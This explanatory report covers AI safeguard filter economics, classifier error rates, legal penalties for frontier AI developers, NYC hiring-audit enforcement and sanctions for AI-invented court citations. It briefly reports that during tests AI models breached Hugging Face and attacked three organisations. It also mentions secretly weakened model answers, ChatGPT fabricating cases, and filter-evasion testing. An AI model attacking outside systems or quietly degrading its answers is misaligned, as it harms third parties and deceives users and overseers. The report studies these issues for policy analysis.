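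If the second check costs 5 cents per request, running it on all traffic would cost $500,000 a day, while running it only on flagged requests would cost about $500. The developer can therefore afford a more sensitive first filter. Suppose a looser setting catches 99% of harmful requests but flags 1% of harmless ones. After the second check, 94 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests remain flagged. Compared with the original setting, the system catches about four more harmful requests, which prevents about $190,000 of harm a day. It also blocks 1,800 more harmless requests, which costs $9,000, and spends $4,500 more on checks.

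The looser setting looks much worse if people have to read every flag. A reviewer who takes five minutes per case can handle about 90 a day. At that rate, the original setting with a second check needs just over three reviewers, and the looser one needs 23. Without a second check, the original setting would need 112.

Review capacity can therefore determine the threshold. Since nearly all of a first filter's flags are false, a developer that can review C of N requests has to keep the false-positive rate below about C/N. Three reviewers can read 270 cases, so with no second check the rate must be below 0.003%. To meet that limit, the developer would have to flag only the most obvious cases and accept lower sensitivity. If it flags more cases than reviewers can handle, they will fall behind or rush, and will also miss harmful requests.

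People are too slow to approve each request while the user waits, so it makes more sense for a filter to block requests immediately and for reviewers to examine accounts afterwards. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. If false flags were random, a user who sends 1,000 requests at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would get one on average, and ten or more only about once in nine million cases. But some users trigger far more false flags than others because of their work. A virologist may trigger the filter every day, so a reviewer needs to know the user's occupation before treating ten flags as evidence of misuse.

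### Error rates of deployed filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed series of measurements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen requests and answers. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In Anthropic's automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more computation.

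A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a two-stage system like the one in the example. The first stage is a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to the model's own activations. It adds very little computation because the model has already produced those activations. Only suspicious exchanges go to the second stage, which combines the probe with a separate filter model that reads the request and the answer together. In production, this system refused about 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, 10 million requests would produce 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 at the earlier rate.

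The filters on Fable 5 intervene far more often than the earlier filters, in just under 5% of sessions at launch. This figure counts sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate per request. If a session has 20 requests and flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests. The increase probably has more to do with the filters' scope than their accuracy, because they cover most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity, while the earlier filters covered a narrow set of questions about weapons.

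Before restoring access in July, Anthropic added a filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but it also mistakenly flags routine coding and debugging more often. In August the company narrowed the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the older model by about 85% in its tests, with the clearest improvement on everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Most of the original biology switches were therefore avoidable.

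Refusal rates closely approximate false positive rates because almost all traffic is harmless, but they don't measure sensitivity, the share of harmful requests that the filters catch. Anthropic assesses sensitivity mainly by having people try to defeat the filters. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a method that unlocked a whole class of harmful answers, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. These results show that defeating the filters takes effort, but they don't measure sensitivity in daily use, which Anthropic could estimate by planting known cases in its traffic.

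Low error rates can also add up over a long task. If an AI agent takes 1,000 steps and a filter has an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. OpenAI warned in September that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly pause or stop long tasks, including ones unrelated to security, Fried reported. For agents, V in the threshold formula may be hours of lost work instead of one unanswered question.

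### The burden on legitimate users

False positives mostly affect people whose work resembles misuse. Many cyber defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber functions would also block some legitimate efforts to fix weaknesses. A blocked defender may leave a flaw open for an attacker, so V should include the harm the defender would have prevented.

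Users can at least work around a restriction they know about. Fable 5 also launched with limits on requests related to developing advanced AI models, and Anthropic at first didn't tell users when these limits applied. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic later made the limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits can mislead researchers, who may take a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do. Users also can't complain about a limit they don't know about, so the developer loses one of its few ways to discover false positives.

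Monitoring takes away some of users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It then deletes nearly all of the data, doesn't train models on it and logs every time a person looks at it. These limits are sensible, but a law firm or hospital may still be unable to let Anthropic keep its data. OpenAI faces the same conflict and warned in April that its more permissive models might not be available to customers who don't let it retain their data.

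Access is also unequal. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting favours companies that can afford the compliance work, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on must deal with the flaws the tools discover. To reduce this gap, OpenAI has given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning, and Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. But a free scan gives a maintainer less control than direct access to the model, and individuals still can't apply for Daybreak Red.

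There is a reasonable case for some unequal access. Anthropic's approach gives priority to software whose failure would hurt the most people, and each additional user is another account that someone could steal or misuse. These reasons support giving some users access first better than they support excluding others long-term. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools.

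### What open-weight models leave to protect

A restriction prevents only the harm that a user couldn't do with another tool. In the threshold formula, H should therefore be the *extra* harm that the restricted model makes possible. Suppose users could already do 99% of the damage in the example with a freely downloadable model. H then falls from $50,000 to $500, and the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 101. The first filter's flags no longer justify blocking, because their 1-in-106 chance of being correct is below the new threshold.

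The suspension of Fable 5 shows how much this comparison can matter. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. By the company's account, the government had shut down a model over an ability that was already widely available. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for such cases. The draft scale's first criterion is how far a method takes the user beyond existing tools.

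Access limits mainly gain time. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. How much the delay helps defenders depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws has become the bottleneck, so giving more people a tool for finding flaws would do little good unless maintainers also get help fixing them.

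## How fines and other sanctions are set in law

A developer can drop its own access limits at any time, but it can be penalized for breaking a legal duty. The maximum fine for one breach ranges from $1 million in California to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover in the EU.

### The statutory maximums

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the EU's penalty rules as amended in July 2026. California's are in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly copied New York's amounts. The penalties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) are only proposals because Congress has not passed the bill.

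| Law and type of breach | Maximum | Counting unit | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Share of turnover | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Fines since August 2025 |
| EU, most other breaches | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | Share of turnover | As above | Fines since August 2025; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
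| EU, misleading information | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | Share of turnover | As above | Fines since August 2025 |
| EU, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | Share of turnover | European Commission | August 2026 |
| California | $1 million | Per violation | State Attorney General | January 2026 |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Per violation | State Attorney General | January 2027 |
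| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | Per violation | State Attorney General | January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million | Per violation per day | US Attorney General, and state ones who opt in | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million | Per violation per day | US Attorney General | Not law |

Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* gives the starting date for most EU fines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives California's starting date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the $10 million figure for emergency orders.

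The three states penalise large developers for the same four failures: not publishing or filing a proper document, making a false statement about risk, not reporting an incident, and not following the developer's own safety framework. Illinois also penalises them for not getting the yearly audit. These laws do not penalise causing a catastrophe in itself, so a developer that followed a weak framework could cause one without owing a fine under them.

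California and New York both cut their maximum fines before the laws took effect. California's bill originally allowed $10 million, and its sponsors lowered the figure to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as PYMNTS reported. For the developer that saves $2 million by skipping safety tests, a $10 million fine would outweigh the saving if the chance of having to pay it were more than 20%, while a single $1 million fine would not outweigh it even if the fine were certain.

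### What the counting unit changes

A flat cap sets one maximum fine for any number of breaches, as in the earlier example of ten releases. None of the laws in the table has such a cap for a whole case.

When a law sets fines per violation, the total depends on how prosecutors and courts divide up what the company did. Suppose a developer skips the tests that its framework requires for one model, then publishes a report claiming that it ran them. A court could count this as one violation or as three: breaking the framework, making a false statement and publishing a deficient report. Counting three would raise the maximum fine in California from $1 million to $3 million. In New York and Illinois, the maximum could rise to $7 million each if the second and third violations count as "subsequent" ones, but the penalty sections leave unclear whether breaches in the same case do. If all three states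 sued in 2028, the developer's maximum fine for the same conduct could therefore be anywhere from $3 million to $17 million. If skipping the tests saved $2 million, the chance of paying the maximum would have to be 67% to deter the developer at the low figure, but only 12% at the high one.

A daily fine grows with the length of the violation, as the gain often does. If a violation saves $2 million a year, or about $5,500 a day, the expected fine at $1 million a day exceeds the saving when the chance of paying is above 0.55%, however long the violation lasts. Daily counting also partly makes up for infrequent audits, because the fine for a violation found after two years is twice the fine for one found after one year. But the harm has also lasted twice as long, and the auditor must be able to prove when the violation began.

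Daily fines can add up to a huge maximum even for a small fault. Under the FRONTIER Act, leaving one required item out of a report for a year could bring a fine of up to $365 million. A court could impose much less, because the bill sets only a maximum. A 2025 Senate bill, quoted by Congress.wiki, would instead have set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers that break its rules.

Basing a fine on a share of turnover adjusts it to the size of the company. The EU's percentages exceed its fixed amounts once turnover passes €500 million, or €750 million for misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies instead. A start-up with €5 million in turnover that breaks the high-risk rules can owe at most €150,000. It can probably pay that, but if it saves €2 million by breaking the rules, the fine won't deter it.

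The rule for general-purpose models has no such exception. A developer with the same €5 million turnover could in principle owe €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Turnover is a better guide to what a company can pay than to what it gained by breaking the rules. Two companies with the same turnover face the same maximum fine, even if one saved a hundred times as much as the other by not complying.

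### What the maximums could deter

Under Becker's condition, the largest gain a fine can outweigh is the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it. The next table applies this rule to a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue. It assumes the developer commits one violation, considers only average gains and losses, pays the maximum fine if an authority detects the violation, and faces no other sanction or lawsuit.

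| Rule | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred at 10% detection | At 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, prohibited practice | $700 million | $70 million | $350 million |
| EU, most other breaches, or a general-purpose model | $300 million | $30 million | $150 million |
| EU, misleading information | $100 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
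| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | $9 million | $45 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 45 days | $450 million | $45 million | $225 million |

This developer earns $1 million in less than an hour. The state fines could still get it to file a report on time, since filing costs little and the Attorney General can easily notice a missing report, but they are very unlikely to make it delay a profitable model for a month of tests. Bad publicity may deter it more than the fines do.

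The figures for the EU and the FRONTIER Act are probably too high, because authorities rarely impose the maximum. If a typical fine were a tenth of the maximum, every figure in the last two columns would fall by nine-tenths. The 10% column also doesn't suit every breach. Outsiders would easily notice if a developer kept selling a model after an emergency order, but the developer might use the model internally for weeks without their finding out.

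### What raises or lowers a fine

The state laws tie the fine to the severity of the violation and give little other guidance on how to set it. The AI Act lists many factors for national authorities and the AI Office to consider, including the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered, any financial gain, the company's size, and whether the breach was intentional or negligent.

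Deliberate breaches deserve higher fines partly because people who break a rule on purpose usually hide it. If auditors find half of careless breaches but only a tenth of concealed ones, the fine for a concealed breach has to be five times as high to produce the same expected penalty. For general-purpose models, the Commission can impose a fine only if it finds intent or negligence.

A fine based on harm depends partly on luck. Two developers may skip the same tests, and only one may have an accident. If the fine depends mostly on the damage, the luckier developer pays little for taking the same risk.

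A fine that takes account of the gain from a breach comes closer to Becker's condition only if the authority also allows for the chance that it would have missed the breach.

New York and Illinois triple the maximum for repeat violations. The EU list doesn't mention repetition, though an authority can count it under "any other aggravating or mitigating factor". The list includes fines that other authorities already imposed for the same conduct, which helps prevent double punishment.

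Cooperation and self-reporting can also affect an EU fine, but the act doesn't specify by how much. Suppose a developer discovers its own breach and expects a $20 million fine if the authority finds it, which it thinks is 10% likely. Staying silent costs $2 million on average, so the developer will report the breach only if the fine for doing so is below $2 million, a discount of more than 90%. If the chance of discovery were 50%, any discount above 50% would be enough. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that such discounts needn't weaken deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay about $2 million whether or not it plans to report itself. But a developer that can't predict its discount has less reason to report.

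The EU's lower fine for misleading information creates a related problem, because lying can cost a developer less than telling the truth. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in turnover would owe the full $300 million if it answered an authority's questions truthfully. Lying would add at most $100 million. If the authority has a probability p of discovering the truth anyway, the expected fine for lying is at most p × $400 million, which is less than $300 million whenever p is below 75%. The AI Office can reduce this temptation by inspecting the developer's records itself, since it may enter business premises in the EU, copy files and question staff.

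### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it meets conditions set in advance. California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, for example, make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Illinois also lets developers comply with federal rules instead of its own. The state's emergency management agency must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent requirements, including independent audits. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rules counts as compliant as long as it follows them. If it doesn't, it violates the Illinois act and can owe the same fines. The executive order of June 2026 wouldn't qualify, because its review is voluntary and it requires no audits.

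The FRONTIER Act would override much of the three state laws. States could no longer set their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, but their attorneys general could opt in and sue under the federal act. Developers would have a single set of rules but face a much higher maximum penalty for any violation that lasts more than a few days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offers weaker protection against fines. The Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, but following the code doesn't rule one out. Under amendments the EU adopted in July, if a company breaks the binding commitments that ended an AI Office investigation, the office can reopen the case and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

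Safe harbours reduce the risk of wrongful penalties, but they also remove the reason to do more than the standard requires. That is a serious drawback for frontier AI, where a standard that took two years to write may be several model generations out of date.

### Orders to stop, restrict or withdraw

The AI Office can also order a company to fix a system within a set period, or withdraw or recall it from the EU market. It must first send the company its preliminary findings, and must publish the final decision with the company's name. It can also make the company repay the costs of the investigation.

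Daily payments put pressure on companies that ignore such orders or refuse an inspection. The July amendments cap them at 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. This ambiguous wording most plausibly means 5% of an average day's turnover, or about $1.4 million a day for the developer with $10 billion in annual turnover. The payments apply to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose developer also built the underlying model.

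Lost sales can cost a large developer far more than a fine. If a 45-day suspension stopped products that bring in half of its revenue, the developer would lose about $616 million in sales. Even a 10% chance of such a suspension is an expected loss of $62 million. But a suspension also harms customers who depend on the model, so a regulator may hesitate to impose one.

California's action against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was much narrower. On 11 November 2026 the state barred its taxis from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its taxis were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

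A fine would have left the cars on the freeways. The ban removed them regardless of what Waymo could afford to pay, and gave the company a reason to fix the fault quickly, since it loses freeway business until it does. But according to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that also holds on freeways, the ban puts passengers who switch to ordinary cars at greater risk.

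A regulator could restrict an AI model in the same way, for example by barring it from unsupervised cyber work and allowing everything else. Enforcing such a limit would be harder, because a regulator can't see what a model does on a developer's servers without logs or inspections, while anyone can see a driverless car on a freeway.

The strength of a restriction also depends on the penalty for ignoring it. The penalty for operating a frontier model without the required disclosure statement is $1,000 a day in Illinois and, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), in New York too. That is $365,000 a year in each state. The FRONTIER Act would set the penalty for the same omission at $10,000 a day. Wilfully defying one of the Act's emergency orders would be a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.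 The threat of prison can deter executives whose company would pay their fines.

None of these laws requires frontier developers to hold a licence, so regulators cannot revoke one. The closest equivalent is an EU notified body's power to withdraw a high-risk system's certificate.

### Lawsuits, insurance and informants

Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out that the Illinois act doesn't give injured people a right to sue. New York's act doesn't either. But the Illinois act leaves existing legal remedies in place, so a victim may still be able to sue for negligence. Evidence that the developer skipped tests its own framework required could help such a case.

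Damages can deter a large developer when the fine is too small. Suppose that skipping tests raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point, and that victims have a 50% chance of winning full compensation. The developer's expected liability rises by $2.5 million, more than the $2 million it saves by skipping them. For a start-up with $5 million in assets, the increase is only $12,500, because it can't pay more than it has. Lawsuits also do little about harms that are small for each victim or hard to trace, such as unfair loan refusals. Under the AI Act, a refused applicant can complain to the authorities and ask the bank to explain the role a high-risk system played in the decision.

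Insurance can have the same effect if the insurer sees how careful the developer is, as Shavell pointed out. An insurer that knew about the skipped tests would charge at least $2.5 million more a year, so running the tests would be cheaper. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer, which would make detection more likely. But it would struggle to price the risk because there have been hardly any catastrophes. Insurance against fines would have the opposite effect unless premiums rose with violations, because the insurer would pay instead of the violator.

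Whistleblower protection raises the chance of detection, which adds more to the expected penalty when fines are large. If the chance rises from 10% to 20%, the expected penalty grows by $100,000 for a $1 million fine and by $9 million for a $90 million fine. California gives whistleblowers a private right to sue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Courts there can shift the burden of proof to the employer, quickly issue temporary orders and award legal fees to employees who win, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The legislature removed contractors from the bill's protection, even though developers may use them for safety tests.

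Illinois requires large developers to give anonymous whistleblowers monthly updates on the internal investigation into their report. It protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. The US securities regulator pays its whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. A similar share of a $1 million AI fine would be at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk their career.

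### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission may soon open the first formal investigations of frontier developers under the AI Act, over breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. During tests, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected any organisation in the EU.

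According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission must hear a company's response to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

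The outcome may depend on the act's exemption for research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument makes practical sense, since the tests took place inside the companies but the damage occurred outside them. But a court may read the exemption more broadly than the Commission does.

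If the Commission wins, each company could owe up to 3% of its yearly turnover. If the exemption protects the companies, developers will have little reason to fear an EU fine for what their models do in tests, however often auditors or the developers themselves reveal such incidents.

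## Two penalty regimes in operation: hiring tools and court filings

The frontier AI laws are too new to have a record of fines, but two other regimes have been running since 2023. New York City can fine employers that use automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit, and courts punish people who file documents citing cases that an AI system invented. Violations should be much easier to notice in court, because applicants don't see the hiring tool that rejects them, while a court filing normally goes to an opponent who wants to find fault with it and a judge who has to rule on it.

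### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates "impact ratios", which compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

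The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the audit it posts shows a very low one. However, US officials and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination under other laws, so a posted audit can become evidence against the employer.

The law also covers fewer tools than its title suggests. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors such as human judgement. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

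Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation can bring at most $547,500 in fines a year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. Applicants can't sue under the law, and those who never learn that a tool screened them have no reason to complain.

### Looking for audits at 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers chose 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed.

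They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

That leaves 253 employers with city jobs and no visible audit, and the study can't show how many of them broke the law. Some may not have used a tool, or may have used one in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding an audit they had paid for. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which the law allows.

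The posted audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that mark. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer's lawyers may well prefer risking a city fine to publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. The data are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it.

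### The state's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies' posted bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The city's reviewers had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or the technical experts in another department.

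Complaints worked no better. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city received two complaints in two years, and when state auditors made 12 test calls to its hotline, only three reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the chance of detection, which differs greatly between employers that post a faulty audit and those that post nothing.

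A faulty posted audit has about a 3% chance of being detected each year, under two assumptions. The first is that all 17 potential violations were real and included the city's one finding, which puts the city's sensitivity at 1 in 17, or about 6% (95% confidence interval 1% to 27%). The second, which is generous, is that the city reviewed every posted audit once in the two years, so the yearly chance of detection is half the sensitivity.

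Employers that posted nothing could expect to be caught only if someone complained, and the city received about one complaint a year. If 1,000 employers were breaking the law by posting nothing, and every complaint exposed one of them, each had a 0.1% chance of being caught per year. Nobody knows how many such employers there were, so the table covers the range from 100 to 10,000.

| Employer | Yearly chance of detection | Expected penalty for a year's violation |
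|---|---|---|
| Posts a faulty audit | 3% (range 0.5% to 14%) | $16,000 ($2,700 to $74,000) |
| Uses a covered tool and posts nothing | 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) | $550 ($55 to $5,500) |

The penalties in the table are probably overestimates, because they are based on the city always imposing the maximum fine for the full year. The state's auditors found that enforcement actions were rare and that the city didn't check whether employers had fixed the problem.

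If a proper audit costs an employer $20,000 a year (an invented figure), skipping it saves money on average unless the chance of a $547,500 fine is above 3.7%. For employers that posted no audit, the chance was far lower. An employer that posted an audit of doubtful quality was about 30 times as likely to be caught as one that posted nothing, so posting nothing was safer.

### What changed after the audit

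The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult its technical experts and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

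These reforms could make posting no audit even more attractive to employers. Suppose better reviews raise the city's sensitivity from 6% to 60%. An employer that posts a faulty audit would then face a 30% yearly chance of detection instead of 3%. If every complaint reached the department, and complaints quadrupled as a result, the yearly chance for an employer that posts no audit would rise only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

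The city would have to look for silent employers itself, and sources differ on whether it can. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement but the city rarely uses it. The auditors suggested starting with federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints that name employers or vendors.

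The department has become more ambitious since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. He has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and algorithmic decisions are among his priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that he stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech in the autumn of 2026. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. If that study counts the employers that use such tools, it could supply the number that Wright and colleagues lacked.

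### Invented citations in court

The best-known case of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When their opponent and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge found bad faith largely because of what the lawyers did after the citations were questioned.

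Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, has tracked cases involving AI hallucinations in court filings since April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so the database leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

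Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. In March 2026, when the database had 982 cases, US lawyers were solely responsible for 257 and self-represented US parties for 412, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026).

Sanctions vary widely:

- **No fine.** An Australian court dismissed a self-represented man's appeal, which cited fictitious authorities, but didn't penalise him.
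- **Loss of the case.** A court in Maine dismissed a self-represented party's complaint and ordered payment of the opponent's legal fees and costs.
- **A personal fine.** In a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer had to pay $2,500 for invented quotations, according to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.
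- **Removal from the case.** In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs after three faulty filings. The lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

The highest penalty among 342 US cases up to October 2025 was $31,100, according to *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*. That is much less than New York City's maximum penalty for hiring tools, but a lawyer is much more likely to have to pay.

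Nobody has measured how much more likely detection is. Suppose an opponent looks up the citations in 60% of filings, and the judge's staff independently do so in 50%. The chance that at least one of them finds an invented case is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. It would be lower if the case settled early or the opponent had no lawyer. It would also be lower for a false statement about a real case, because the reader has to study the decision to notice the error.

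### Careless and calculated violations

Knowingly citing a fake case makes no financial sense if the chance of detection is 80%. The lawyer might save two hours of research worth $600, but with a $5,000 fine, the expected penalty would be $4,000.

But careless lawyers don't know that the citation is fake. They decide only whether to check a draft that may or may not contain one. If x is the chance that it does, d the chance of detection, F the sanction and k the cost of checking, then checking pays when

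x × d × F > k

The table uses d = 80% and k = $600.

| Chance that the draft contains a fake | Expected penalty with a $5,000 fine | Sanction needed to make checking pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $800 | $3,750 |
| 5% | $200 | $15,000 |
| 1% | $40 | $75,000 |

A fine that easily deters a deliberate fake may therefore be too small to make people check. The problem gets worse as AI tools improve, because each unchecked draft becomes less risky. Better tools still reduce the number of fakes, but if people check less as a result, the reduction is smaller than expected from the tools' error rates alone. In reality, F also includes lost clients and damage to a lawyer's reputation, which can far exceed the fine.

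Whether a lawyer checks depends on the x that the lawyer believes in. Someone who thinks the tool never invents cases won't check, however large the fine is. Lawyers may have believed this about specialised legal research tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools invented material at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better.

Repeat errors suggest that carelessness is common. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* (June 2026) describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more. The Delaware lawyer also filed a correction, which removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. Once a judge has found one fake, the next filing will almost certainly be read closely, so no one weighing the odds would risk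 another. But these examples are conspicuous ones and can't show how often sanctioned lawyers reoffend.

Making checks cheaper may reduce carelessness more than raising fines would. If software cuts the cost of a check from $600 to $25, a $5,000 fine makes checking financially worthwhile whenever x is above about 0.6%, compared with 15% before. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for such checks from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation.

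Courts have mostly relied on rules and training. Florida now requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, argues that new rules are probably unnecessary because lawyers already have a duty to supervise work done in their name. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* observes that fake citations have persisted despite court orders on AI use, ethics opinions and courses for lawyers. That doesn't prove these measures failed, since there might have been more fake citations without them. A fair test would compare courts that adopted a verification rule with similar courts that didn't, before and after the change.

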